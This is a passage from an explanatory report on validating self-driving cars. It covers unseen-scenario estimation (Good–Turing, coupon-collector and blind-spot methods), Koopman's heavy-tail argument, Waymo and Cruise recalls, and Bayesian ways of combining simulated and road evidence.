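| Known to the developer | Area 1: following a car on a dry motorway | Area 2: low sun that blinds a camera, found in testing |
| Unknown to the developer | Area 4: a strange event that the car would handle anyway | Area 3: a strange event that the car would misread |

When testers discover a dangerous scenario, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a successful fix moves it to area 1. The size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each one occurs and how much harm it causes.

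The developer can estimate the risk of each scenario in area 2. For area 3, the developer must show with sufficient confidence that the residual risk, which remains after all testing and correction, meets the acceptance criteria. A draft of the standard from ISO (2021) gives the example of one accident in a set number of kilometres, based on traffic statistics.

Developers can shrink area 3 by generating new scenarios, but they can't expect to empty it that way. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, found no automated generator that completely covers the real world. Developers therefore need to estimate the unseen mass, the total probability of all kinds of event nobody has yet observed.

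### Counting the kinds seen once

Alan Turing and Irving Good developed a way to estimate unseen mass at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, as Favaro, Nipoti and Teh (2014) recount in *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics*. Ecologists use it to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. If n is the number of observations and f₁ the number of kinds seen exactly once, then

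unseen mass ≈ f₁ / n

To see why, suppose one of the n observations, chosen at random, had not happened yet. It would be of a new kind only if its kind appeared exactly once among the n, which has probability f₁/n. The next real observation should be of a new kind about as often.

Suppose a fleet has recorded 100,000 traffic events, and 40 kinds of event appear only once. The chance that the next event is of a new kind is then about 40 in 100,000, or one in 2,500. If the cars record one event every ten miles, they will meet a new kind about every 25,000 miles.

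The kinds seen a few times contain further information. Suppose the same records look like this, and every other kind appears dozens of times:

| Times a kind appears | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such kinds | 40 | 15 | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Good and Toulmin used these counts in 1956 to forecast how fast discoveries will slow down. If the fleet collects γ times as many events again, the chance that the next one is new will have fallen to about

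(1/n) × (f₁ − 2γf₂ + 3γ²f₃ − 4γ³f₄ + …)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen twice, and so on. After another 50,000 events (γ = 0.5), the sum in brackets comes to about 30, which means a new kind every 34,000 miles or so. But for another 300,000 events, the running total of the first five terms goes from 40 to −50, 166, −374 and 1,246, and a probability can't be negative. Favaro and colleagues note that this instability typically appears once the new sample is larger than the old one. The fleet's first million miles can therefore help to forecast the next half million, but not the next hundred million.

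*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same statistics to software testing, where a program called a fuzzer generates inputs to search for faults. Each path through the tested software counts as a species. In tests on six programs, lasting a combined 8.2 months, the estimates became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. Böhme also used unseen mass to measure residual risk. If no input has yet exposed a certain kind of fault, the first input to expose it will be of a new kind, so the probability of such an input can't be greater than the combined probability of all new kinds.

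The same reasoning gives only a weak limit for cars. If the next event has a 0.04 percent chance of being a kind not yet seen, new kinds of fatal event could happen as often as once every 25,000 miles, while human drivers cause a death about once every 92 million miles. To bring the limit down to the human rate, the fleet would need to record 9.2 million events over 92 million miles, with only one kind of event appearing exactly once.

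### Collecting every type

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, asked how much driving data a developer needs before a list of scenario types counts as complete. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, like working out how many packets a collector of football pictures must buy to get every player. They added one imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen probability, p, because developers don't know how many types exist. They then simulated random draws and counted how many it took to see every type, including the imaginary one.

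When the missing type is much rarer than all the others, the number of scenarios needed depends almost entirely on its probability, p. The chance of missing it in n draws is about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when n is 3/p and to 1 percent when n is 4.6/p. This is the same rule as for failure-free miles, with scenarios in place of miles. In one study's example with 45 motorway types and 50,000 recorded scenarios, a missing type with a probability of one in 10,000 required 46,561 scenarios at 99 percent confidence, so the list passed. It failed for a type ten times rarer, which would have required more than 500,000 scenarios. Three of the study's four sets of frequencies were invented, so the numbers illustrate the method and don't describe real traffic.

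The method limits the probability of each missing type, but not their combined probability. Suppose traffic includes 1,000 rare types, each with a probability of one in 100,000. In 50,000 recorded scenarios, about 393 of them would appear and 607 would not. No missing type is more common than one in 10,000, yet together they make up 0.6 percent of traffic, or one scenario in 165. Good–Turing estimation would give this total, because about 303 types would appear exactly once, and 303/50,000 is 0.6 percent. The coupon collector's calculation would give some warning, since it also requires every known rare type to appear again, which would take over 400,000 scenarios, but it would not show how much of traffic was missing.

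### Kinds seen only a few times

A single recording of a cyclist in snow removes that kind of event from the unseen mass, but hardly shows that the car can handle it. In April 2026, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, proposed counting such cases too. They choose a threshold τ and add up the probability of every state seen fewer than τ times:

B(τ) = Σ P(x), over all states x seen fewer than τ times

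With τ = 1, this is the unseen mass. For the fleet's records above, Good–Turing estimation with τ = 5 gives (40 + 2×15 + 3×8 + 4×5 + 5×4)/100,000, or 0.134 percent. The car would meet an event of a kind seen fewer than five times about every 7,500 miles, more than three times as often as a completely new one.

Pal and colleagues tested the idea on data from wearable motion sensors and on 275 hospital admissions, not on driving. In both cases, about 95 percent of the probability belonged to states seen fewer than five times. They take the similar results as a sign that such blind spots are common wherever machine learning is used, but the evidence for that is thin. There are thousands of possible diagnoses, so most of the 275 admissions will have one that few others share. The sensor result came from an especially fine division of movements, and a coarser one would have given a lower figure.

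They also calculated these results from the recorded frequencies instead of using Good–Turing estimation, so a state that never appears gets a probability of zero. For τ = 1, the blind spot would therefore always be zero, however much was missing. The definition is still useful for driving, especially a version that weights each state by how much harm a failure would do. A developer could use it to decide which rare conditions to record next.

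### When the counts mislead

All these estimates assume that observations are independent, but traffic events tend to come in bursts. If a tree falls across a road, a fleet may pass it ten times in one morning. Suppose all 100,000 events came in bursts of ten, and 40 kinds occurred in only one burst each. Each of these kinds would appear ten times in the records, so f₁ and the estimated unseen mass would both be zero. Counting each burst as a single observation gives an estimate of 40/10,000, or 0.4 percent. *Just Wing It* (2024) proves that when neighbouring observations depend strongly on each other, the error in Good–Turing estimation may never disappear, however much data there is. It also develops an estimator that avoids the problem.

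The sample must also come from the traffic the car will meet later. Hauer and colleagues point out that more data from the flatlands is unlikely to reveal the scenarios common in the mountains. A sample can also become outdated, because a new kind of vehicle or a change in traffic law can add scenarios that were impossible when the data were collected. This is one reason why ISO 21448 requires developers to plan before release for monitoring in the field.

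Scenarios selected by engineers or search programs are not a representative sample of what happens on the road either. Böhme's limit applies to what the fuzzer will find if it continues, and the fuzzer favours certain inputs. Similarly, if an adversarial search stops finding new kinds of failure, that shows the search is exhausted, but cars could still fail in new ways on the road.

The hardest assumption to satisfy is that the categories were fixed in advance. As with coverage scores, broad categories can make the data look complete, because the estimated unseen mass is zero when every observed category appears more than once. If every event gets its own category because no two are identical, the estimate is 100 percent. When Pal and colleagues divided one set of movements into 14, 44 and then 78 states, the blind spot grew with each finer division. Fixing the categories first stops a developer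 from choosing them to get a preferred estimate, but they may still be the wrong ones.

Ordinary things can combine into a new case. Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, gives an example in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*. A pedestrian may rest a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, and a road worker may hold a stop sign on a pole. A car should stop at the first and continue when the way is clear, but it should wait at the second until the worker turns the sign round. A scenario library might file both under "person next to stop sign" and count that category as covered. Koopman's team also tested an early perception system whose training data included plenty of what a human would class as pedestrians. It had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because the data included no rain or roadworks.

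### Freezing the library

There is a simpler test that doesn't require counting kinds. The developer freezes the library, along with a written rule for deciding whether an event belongs to it, and then drives n new miles. Let r be the average number of outside events per mile, meaning events that match nothing in the library. If they occur independently and at a steady rate, the rule for failure-free miles applies to them too, and meeting none in n miles shows that

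r < 3/n, at 95 percent confidence

One outside event raises the limit to 4.7/n, and ten raise it to 17/n.

The library has to stay frozen, or the developer could add each surprise as it occurs and always end with none. Waymo checked its library against its road tests and added the missing cases. This improved the library, but measuring the remaining gap would require a new set of drives. The method also depends on detecting every event outside the library. If the software that sorts the recordings misses half of these events, the limit after a run with no recorded surprises doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

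Now suppose the developer wants to show that outside events kill people no more often than human drivers do, at 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If any of them might be fatal, the limit on r has to be that low:

n = 3 / 0.0000000109 = 275 million miles

This is the RAND figure for driving without a death, so a scenario library that looks complete has not reduced the mileage needed. The total also leaves no allowance for deaths in known scenarios, and reserving half the permitted risk for those would double the distance.

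But most outside events are harmless. If only a fraction q of them are fatal, the death rate they cause is at most q × 3/n. If q is one in 1,000, the developer needs only 275,000 miles, which a fleet of 100 cars could drive in less than a week.

The value of q is hard to prove. Showing directly that fewer than one outside event in 1,000 is fatal takes about 3,000 such events without a death. After 275,000 miles without an outside event, they could still be as common as one every 92,000 miles. At that rate, it would take 275 million miles to encounter 3,000 of them, and longer if they are rarer.

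If they are more common, the developer can establish q sooner, but then q has to be smaller. In n miles the fleet meets about rn outside events. If none is fatal, q is below 3/(rn), and the death rate from outside events is below

r × 3/(rn) = 3/n

The rate r cancels out. Counting outside events and then counting deaths among them always takes as many miles as counting deaths directly.

To save miles, the developer needs evidence about q without waiting for deaths. Engineers could simulate each outside event many times with small changes, or use injury models to estimate how near misses might have ended. Human drivers' crashes provide a rough comparison. Kalra and Paddock's rates imply one death for every 174 reported crashes, so if one outside event in six led to a crash of ordinary severity, q would be about one in 1,000. That figure may be less cautious than this comparison suggests, because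 a car that doesn't recognise what is in front of it may not brake at all, and its crashes could be much worse than average.

### Koopman's heavy tail

A developer who finds a dangerous surprise will normally try to fix it. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argued that how much each fix helps depends on how many different surprises there are. He imagined a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles and a test programme of a billion miles, which is about 25 round trips on every road in the world. The first two rows below are his examples, and the third mixes them equally.

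| Kinds of surprise | How often each occurs | Kinds found in a billion miles | Miles between surprises after fixing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Every 100 million miles | All 100, with luck | No surprises left |
| 100,000 | Every 100 billion miles | About 1,000 | 1.01 million |
| 50 of the first sort, 50,000 of the second | As above | 50 and about 500 | 2.02 million |

All three cars seem equally safe at the start, and each produces about 1,000 surprises during the test. In the second row, the engineers fix about 1,000 faults and the car is only 1 percent safer. Statisticians call this a heavy tail, a set of events that are each extremely rare but so numerous that together they still matter. In the third row, early fixes double the distance between surprises, but then progress almost stops. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concludes that a simple cycle of driving, failing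 and fixing might never make a car acceptably safe.

Simulation helps only if it includes the rare events. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) consider a developer who simulates 10 billion miles based on 100 million miles of recordings. An event that happens on average once every 100 million miles has a 37 percent chance of being absent from the recordings. If there were 1,000 such kinds of event, about 370 would be missing, and the cars would meet one of the missing kinds every 270,000 miles on average. Running the simulation for longer would not add them. Koopman and Wagner conclude that finding enough of the unknown hazardous scenarios may cost more than any developer can afford.

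The arithmetic is correct, but only data can show whether real traffic has such a tail, and Koopman puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. Good–Turing estimation could help settle the question. In the first row, each kind of surprise turns up about ten times and almost none appears only once. In the second, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind seen once, so about 99 percent of future surprises will be new. If a developer published how often its cars' dangerous surprises repeat, outsiders could see which row is closer to the truth. Koopman gives no such counts from a real fleet in the slides or the later essay.

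The argument also assumes that fixing one surprise does not help with the others. That would be true if engineers wrote a separate rule for each. But a network that learns from a mattress on the road may also do better with a sofa, so one fix could remove many kinds of surprise at once. However, Koopman warns in the essay that retraining sometimes fails to correct even the fault it was meant to fix, and he suspects that this is more likely with end-to-end systems.

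### Coping with the unfamiliar

The main reply to Koopman's argument is that a car doesn't need to have seen a situation before to get through it safely. Human drivers regularly meet situations that no instructor mentioned. A car that detects a solid object in its path can brake for it without identifying it. Most unknown scenarios would then belong to area 4 of ISO 21448, the harmless ones, and the heavy tail would cause little harm.

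Waymo's road record is the best evidence of how driverless cars handle situations not seen before. Its cars drove 271 million driverless miles with only three crashes involving a serious injury or death, and they must have met many situations that were in no scenario library. If dangerous surprises had come every million miles, as in Koopman's example, the cars would have met about 270. The upper end of the confidence interval is about nine serious crashes, which would mean that at most one surprise in 30 led to one. This is strong evidence that the cars can handle most unfamiliar situations in the cities where they drive. It doesn't come close to proving that only one surprise in 1,000 is fatal, and it doesn't show how the cars would do in a city with different surprises.

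Some of the credit also belongs to the remote assistants companies employ to advise a car when its software is uncertain. Koopman calls the result a hybrid of computer and human driver, and argues that the industry has in effect admitted that it can't train for every rare case. He sees nothing wrong with this if it is done safely, which depends on four things. The car has to detect when it needs help. The assistant has to understand the scene, possibly including what happened before the call. The assistant also needs enough time and control to solve the problem, and understanding a complicated scene can take tens of seconds. Finally, the assistant's own mistakes have to be rare, since the car usually can't detect them.

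The other general response is to stop. The ISO draft describes a fallback in which the car moves to a "minimal risk condition" after it detects a fault or a limit of its own abilities, such as a sensor blocked by ice. In the 2018 slides, Koopman proposed a design that supports this. A complex program, which may use machine learning, drives the car. A much simpler one, written and checked by traditional methods, monitors whether the car stays within limits that engineers know to be safe, and triggers a safety response if it doesn't. Nobody has to list the scenarios in which the driving program might fail, but the simple program can't protect a pedestrian whom the sensors have missed. Koopman singles out perception as the hardest part to assure, and his examples include systems that failed to detect a person standing next to a light pole or in front of a dark vehicle.

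Both asking for help and stopping depend on the car recognising that something is wrong. Let d be the share of outside events that it recognises, h the chance of a death when it doesn't, and s the chance when it does and responds. The fraction that are fatal is then

q = (1 − d)h + ds

Suppose h is one in 100 and s is one in 100,000. If the car recognises 90 percent of outside events, q is about one in 1,000, the value that reduced the frozen-library test to 275,000 miles. At 99 percent, q is about one in 9,000. At 50 percent, q is one in 200, and the test takes 1.4 million miles.

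Koopman says that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations, and that recognising such situations is far from solved. Developers can measure d for surprises they stage themselves, for instance by leaving all roadworks out of a system's training and then counting how often it flags them as unfamiliar. Generated scenes, such as Waymo's elephant in the road, could provide more cases. These tests are worth doing, but they favour surprises that look strange. The stop sign in a road worker's hand looks ordinary, so a car could misread it without signalling any uncertainty.

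Even a car that always recognises trouble may not get help when it needs it. The calculations above treat outside events as independent, but a power cut could confuse hundreds of cars at once. Koopman points out that operators need enough assistants for such a surge, and plans for hurricanes and earthquakes they have not yet faced. He thinks cars that can handle rare events acceptably without assistants are easily a decade away, if they are possible at all.

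## What have heavily simulated fleets still got wrong on the road?

Waymo says the Critic, the AI model that scores its cars' driving, evaluates millions of road miles a week and tens of billions of miles in simulation. The company still issued five recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. In a recall of driverless cars, the operator notifies NHTSA of a safety defect, then usually changes the software or limits where the cars may drive, without taking them to a garage.

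When a car fails after so much testing, the remedy depends on what was wrong with the tests. If a car drives into a flood, its developer may never have simulated a flood, or may have simulated floods only on slow residential streets. The developer may also have simulated the right flood badly, for example with water that did no harm to the car. The first gap calls for new scenarios and the second for wider variations. In the third case, more tests would not help until someone corrected the simulator.

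The table lists Waymo's recalls and an earlier one by Cruise, which was General Motors' robotaxi company. The vehicle counts are for cars with the affected software, and only a few of those cars failed on the road.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | First remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 950 | Tried to pull over after a collision, dragging a pedestrian | Software update |
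| Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | Stopped for a school bus, then set off too early | Software update |
| Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed for a flooded road but did not stop | Limits on where and when the cars drive |
| Waymo, June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | Software update |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |
| Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software update |

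### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water it might not be able to cross, slowed down and carried on. The Next Web (2026) reported that no one was hurt.

Waymo had evidently considered floods, because its software could already classify water as possibly impassable. The defect affected only higher-speed roads, which suggests that the tests included the wrong variations of floods. When Waymo announced its world model two months earlier, it showed a flooded cul-de-sac, where no car would be driving at 40 mph. But that was a demonstration, not a release test, and Waymo did not specify in its account which floods it had simulated. Waymo may also have simulated this kind of flood accurately but scored slowing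 down as a good enough response. In that case, adding more floods would not have revealed the defect.

Waymo responded the same day by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the risk of flooding was higher. It told TTNews that it was working on further software safeguards. The first remedy therefore narrowed the cars' operational design domain but did not change how they handled deep water.

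### Closed freeway lanes

Six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix in April 2026, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars and staff dealt with closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault suggests that the scenario library may not have combined closed lanes with other hazards. A car could pass separate tests of each without ever having to choose between them. The second could come from untested layouts, or from a simulator in which cones and signs are easier to detect than real ones. Waymo doesn't say how many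 cars each fault affected or what it had simulated beforehand.

The software update reached the whole driverless fleet between 16 and 29 June. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November.

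These later failures are more revealing because Waymo had recalled its fleet over closed lanes by October, and it presumably tested the update on some before releasing it. If it did, the tests must have had the wrong variations, an inaccurate simulation or too lenient a standard. Waymo said the failures arose in unusual circumstances, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). That fits the first explanation, but Waymo gave too little detail to rule out the others.

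California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety", and a spokesman pointed out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the new incidents happened after corrective action for the May ones. One incident involved a traffic break, in which police cars hold back all the traffic behind them. A Waymo car tried to overtake and briefly drove onto the shoulder. A car that had learned to pass slow vehicles might well do this unless its tests included slow vehicles that it must not pass. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo has since stopped freeway driving in its other markets too.

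### Stopped school buses

Drivers in the United States generally have to wait for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but then drove on while children could still be crossing.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a combination of two features. Its cars were already programmed to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software could wrongly classify a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on.

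A scenario library for American streets would presumably include a stopped school bus, but the tests may have been too short. A simulation that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass a few seconds before the mistake. Rerunning recorded bus stops in simulation with the old and new software releases should be a good way to find this kind of fault, but Waymo doesn't say in its account whether engineers tried it. Monitoring on the road caught the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while investigating why their cars were passing stopped buses more often.

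Waymo sent out a fix for its cars illegally passing school buses between 5 and 17 November, after what it called "successful validation", but did not describe the method. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 violations by mid-January, some of them after the fix, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

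At least one of the later violations involved a human mistake. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that on 12 January a remote agent in Michigan answered "No" to a prompt, and the car then drove past a bus with its stop arms out. A simulation that tests the driving software without the remote staff leaves out part of the system that carries passengers, and better images and more realistic traffic would not make up for that.

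NHTSA opened an inquiry into the fix in November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has received no school-bus citation since March. Later changes may have solved the problem, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited.

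### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

In its recall filing, Cruise said the software had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor side impact, because a car stopped in traffic endangers others, but here it caused further injuries. Cruise updated the software to keep cars stationary after such a crash.

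This explains what the software got wrong, but it doesn't show whether Cruise had ever simulated a person trapped under a car. Many tests would have ended before that point. If a program scores a drive by whether the car hits anyone, the result is settled at first contact, and the methods for estimating crash rates count each crash once, whatever the car does next. Even a longer simulation would have needed an accurate model of how a person's body moves in a collision and what the sensors pick up when the person is too close to detect properly.

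Cruise estimated that its cars might have a collision like this, with a risk of serious injury, once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A small fleet would be unlikely to discover such a fault by driving. Developers most need simulation for cases like this, but someone has to think of continuing the test after the crash.

### How far the pattern goes

A library could contain familiar categories like floods, construction zones, school buses and injured pedestrians and still lack the combination that made the car fail. The November recall over hand signals is another example. In August, Waymo had used an officer directing traffic at a crash site to illustrate the kind of scene its software must interpret. The recall followed a crash in which an officer gave directions and something then briefly blocked the car's view of the officer.

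Three of the cases also depend on what happened a few seconds earlier. The car had to keep track of an officer it could no longer see, keep waiting for a bus that had not moved, or allow for a pedestrian who had disappeared under it. A scenario described by its starting speeds and distances can easily leave out this history. Engineers could look for such failures by running existing tests for longer and hiding important road users partway through.

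The evidence doesn't show which weakness in testing is most common. Waymo's three detailed recall reports describe what the cars did and sometimes why, but none describes the tests the software had passed. Testing the wrong variations seems the most likely explanation for the flood and for the closed lanes in the autumn, but Waymo's test records could show that either explanation is wrong.

### What recalls leave out

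A list of recalls is a poor sample for judging simulation because it contains only failures. It leaves out faults that simulation exposed and engineers fixed before release. The counts also don't include how often the cars met each situation. Eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days would be a rate of 11% if the cars had met a hundred closures, but about 0.01% if they had met a hundred thousand.

Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles after one empty car drove into a flood, a low threshold compared with how society treats human error. Six vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January, including a car following the Waymo. Waymo fixed its whole fleet's software within two weeks in both November 2025 and June 2026, while nobody can correct all human drivers at once. The fleet's rate of serious crashes remains far below the human benchmark, but that benchmark comes from surface streets, so the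 comparison offers little reassurance about freeways.

Shared software also spreads faults quickly. The release that caused the school-bus problem reached most of the fleet in mid-September, and the first known failure followed about a week later. Seven cars entered closed lanes on one day in May, and three did so on one day in November. If one car mishandles a road layout, the next one with the same software probably will too.

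Some of the failures caused harm or could have. The Cruise crash seriously injured a pedestrian, and the hand-signal recall followed a collision. NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026. The closed-lane incidents caused no reported collisions or injuries in the autumn, but workers in those zones relied on drivers to stay out.

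### Checking predictions against the road

A developer could test its simulation most directly by publishing predictions before a release and comparing them with what happens on the road. Two of Waymo's published studies allow a rough version of this check, although neither was designed as a forecast.

Schwall and colleagues' 2020 estimate for Phoenix, based on both real and simulated crashes, works out at 1.3 airbag crashes per million miles. Waymo's driverless cars have since had 0.29 per million. The estimate is more than four times the later rate, and chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Nobody can tell how much of it is simulation error, because the software improved for years in between, the later miles come from more cities, and the researchers made some cautious assumptions about other drivers.

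The other comparison looks much closer, but its two figures measure different things. In the simulated Chandler conflicts, Waymo's system removed 93 percent of the serious-injury risk, but this covers only 16 conflicts that someone else started. On the road, Waymo's rate of serious crashes is 95 percent below the human benchmark, and that rate includes any crashes that the Waymo car caused.

A proper forecast would specify the software release, the cities and the period, and give the expected number of each kind of crash. At its average rate, Waymo's fleet should have about 34 injury crashes in the 50 million miles it drives each quarter. Allowing for chance, the count would usually fall between 22 and 45, so a simulation that had predicted 15 would clearly be wrong. Forecasts of serious crashes would be much harder to check, since the fleet has only about one every six months.

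Forecasts of dangerous mistakes that don't end in a crash would be quicker to test. Suppose Waymo's simulations in June had implied that its cars would enter closed freeway lanes about once a month after the update. The autumn incidents would have refuted that prediction within weeks, even if the three cars on 9 November were counted as a single event. Engineers would then have known that their tests were faulty as well as the car.

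## How is simulated evidence combined with road evidence to approve a vehicle?

Before a launch, a developer may have billions of simulated miles and thousands of scenario results, but relatively few road miles with the release it wants approved. Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine this evidence. An assessor states their confidence in the car before the road test, then updates it as the miles accumulate.

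Bayesian confidence of 95 percent means that, given the evidence, there is a 95 percent chance that the car is good enough. Kalra and Paddock's 95 percent instead means that a car no better than human drivers would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time.

### Starting with an opinion

The usual Bayesian method requires a probability for every death rate the car might have. Hardly anyone can justify so much detail, and when a test produces few deaths or none, the details can decide the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two defensible beliefs, and a theorem is used to find the least favourable distribution that agrees with them.

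Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this method to driverless cars, and Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended it. Lorenzo Strigini, a specialist in software reliability, worked on both papers. (Their lead author is not the Zhao of the 2016 lane-change study.)

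Suppose the developer's goal is a death rate g, well below the human rate H, and the assessor's confidence that the car meets it is θ. In the least favourable case, a good car only just meets the goal and a bad car is only just worse than human drivers, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as people is

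C = θ(1 − g)ⁿ / [θ(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − H)ⁿ]

Solving for n gives, very nearly,

n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (H − g)

If H is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, g is a hundredth of that, and θ is 90 percent, the odds that the car is good start at 9 to 1. Confidence of 95 percent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the clean miles only have to multiply the odds by 2.1. That takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. Zhao and colleagues give the results for θ of 10 and 90 percent, and the other rows follow from the formula.

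| Confidence before the road test | Starting odds | Miles without a death for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 476 million |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 273 million |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 144 million |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 69 million |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | None |

An assessor who starts at 50 percent confidence saves almost no road miles compared with Kalra and Paddock's method, and one who starts at 10 percent needs far more. The last row is an extreme case, but it also shows a danger of the method, because an assessor who starts with enough confidence needs no road test at all.

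Even the 69-million-mile test is weak on its own, because a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass it 47 percent of the time. Most of the 95 percent confidence comes from the earlier evidence, so the result is only as reliable as the reasons for the initial 90 percent.

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing that figure on how often similar systems that passed similar checks turned out to be safe, but few driverless systems have a long record to compare with. A simple backup system that engineers can verify by traditional methods and simulated driving without failures would also support the figure. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the simulator misses a fatal type of failure, running it for longer can't raise the assessor's confidence above 80 percent, and the road test takes at least 144 million miles.

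If one death occurs, then by the same theorem an assessor who started with 90 percent confidence would need a total of about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million for an ordinary test that allows one death. The least favourable good car is now almost perfect, with one death in a million billion miles. A death would be very unlikely with such a car, so a single one counts heavily against the belief that the car is good.

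The method can also carry evidence from one release or city to another. Suppose the old release has driven 69 million clean miles. The new release needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million of its own if the assessor is 99 percent certain, and about 170 million if the assessor is 80 percent certain. A fresh test would need fewer than 170 million miles if the assessor had 90 percent confidence in the new release directly, so a vague assurance that an update is probably no worse is of very little use.

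### Shorter road tests

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, by researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car supplier Continental, reviews ten ways to reduce the required test driving. Its basic example, taken from ISO 21448, is an emergency braking system whose developer has to show that needless braking happens no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

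Suppose, for illustration, that people cause one such collision every million miles. At 95 percent confidence, the system has to drive 3 million miles without a false braking. But most false brakings do no harm, so the developer can divide the accepted rate of harm by three probabilities:

accepted rate of false braking = accepted rate of harm / [P(exposed) × P(uncontrollable) × P(severe)]

These are the probabilities that another vehicle is close behind, that its driver can't avoid a crash, and that the crash is severe enough to count. If their product is one in 20, the test shrinks to 150,000 miles. The saving is real only if the probabilities are right. For example, if the system brakes mostly in heavy traffic, another vehicle is more likely to be close behind.

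Another approach measures separately how often a danger occurs and how often the car fails to cope with it. Suppose the car may hit a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van at most once per 100 million miles. If recordings show with 97.5 percent confidence that pedestrians step out this way no more than once every 10,000 miles, the car may fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. Showing that, also with 97.5 percent confidence, takes about 37,000 encounters without a failure, and the combined result then has at least 95 percent confidence. Testing the whole claim on the road would take 300 million miles.

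This is the clearest way to get from simulation to a road requirement, because a computer can easily run 37,000 encounters. However, any error in the simulated encounters directly affects the result, and the developer has to repeat the exercise for every kind of danger.

Several of the other approaches have more basic gaps:

| Approach | How it could save miles | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
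| Extreme value analysis | Estimates the crash rate from near misses | The answer depends heavily on how the tester measures nearness |
| Redundancy | Tests independent sensor channels separately | Channels may share a fault |
| Sequential testing | Lets the tester stop early or continue after a failure | Beating the usual clean-run distance at 99 percent confidence means rejecting a good car about 92 percent of the time |
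| Replaying old recordings | Tests new software without new drives | A new sensor, or a new position for an old one, changes the data |
| Difficult routes | Meets more hazards per mile | No published study converts the results to ordinary driving |
| Scenario tests | Skip uneventful driving | Nobody has set an accepted coverage threshold |

The researchers rated each approach on measurable savings, threats to validity, missing steps and whether it works without access to the car's software. They called the ratings subjective, and most of the evidence comes from other people's studies. They concluded that no approach could fully replace road testing.

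They are also wary of Bayesian methods, because no standard procedure turns expert knowledge or results from an earlier car into an initial confidence. Until one exists, they recommend treating all failure rates as equally likely beforehand, which leads back to the ordinary clean-mile formula. Conservative Bayesian inference addresses part of this objection, since the assessor no longer has to invent a whole distribution, but he still has to justify the 90 percent figure.

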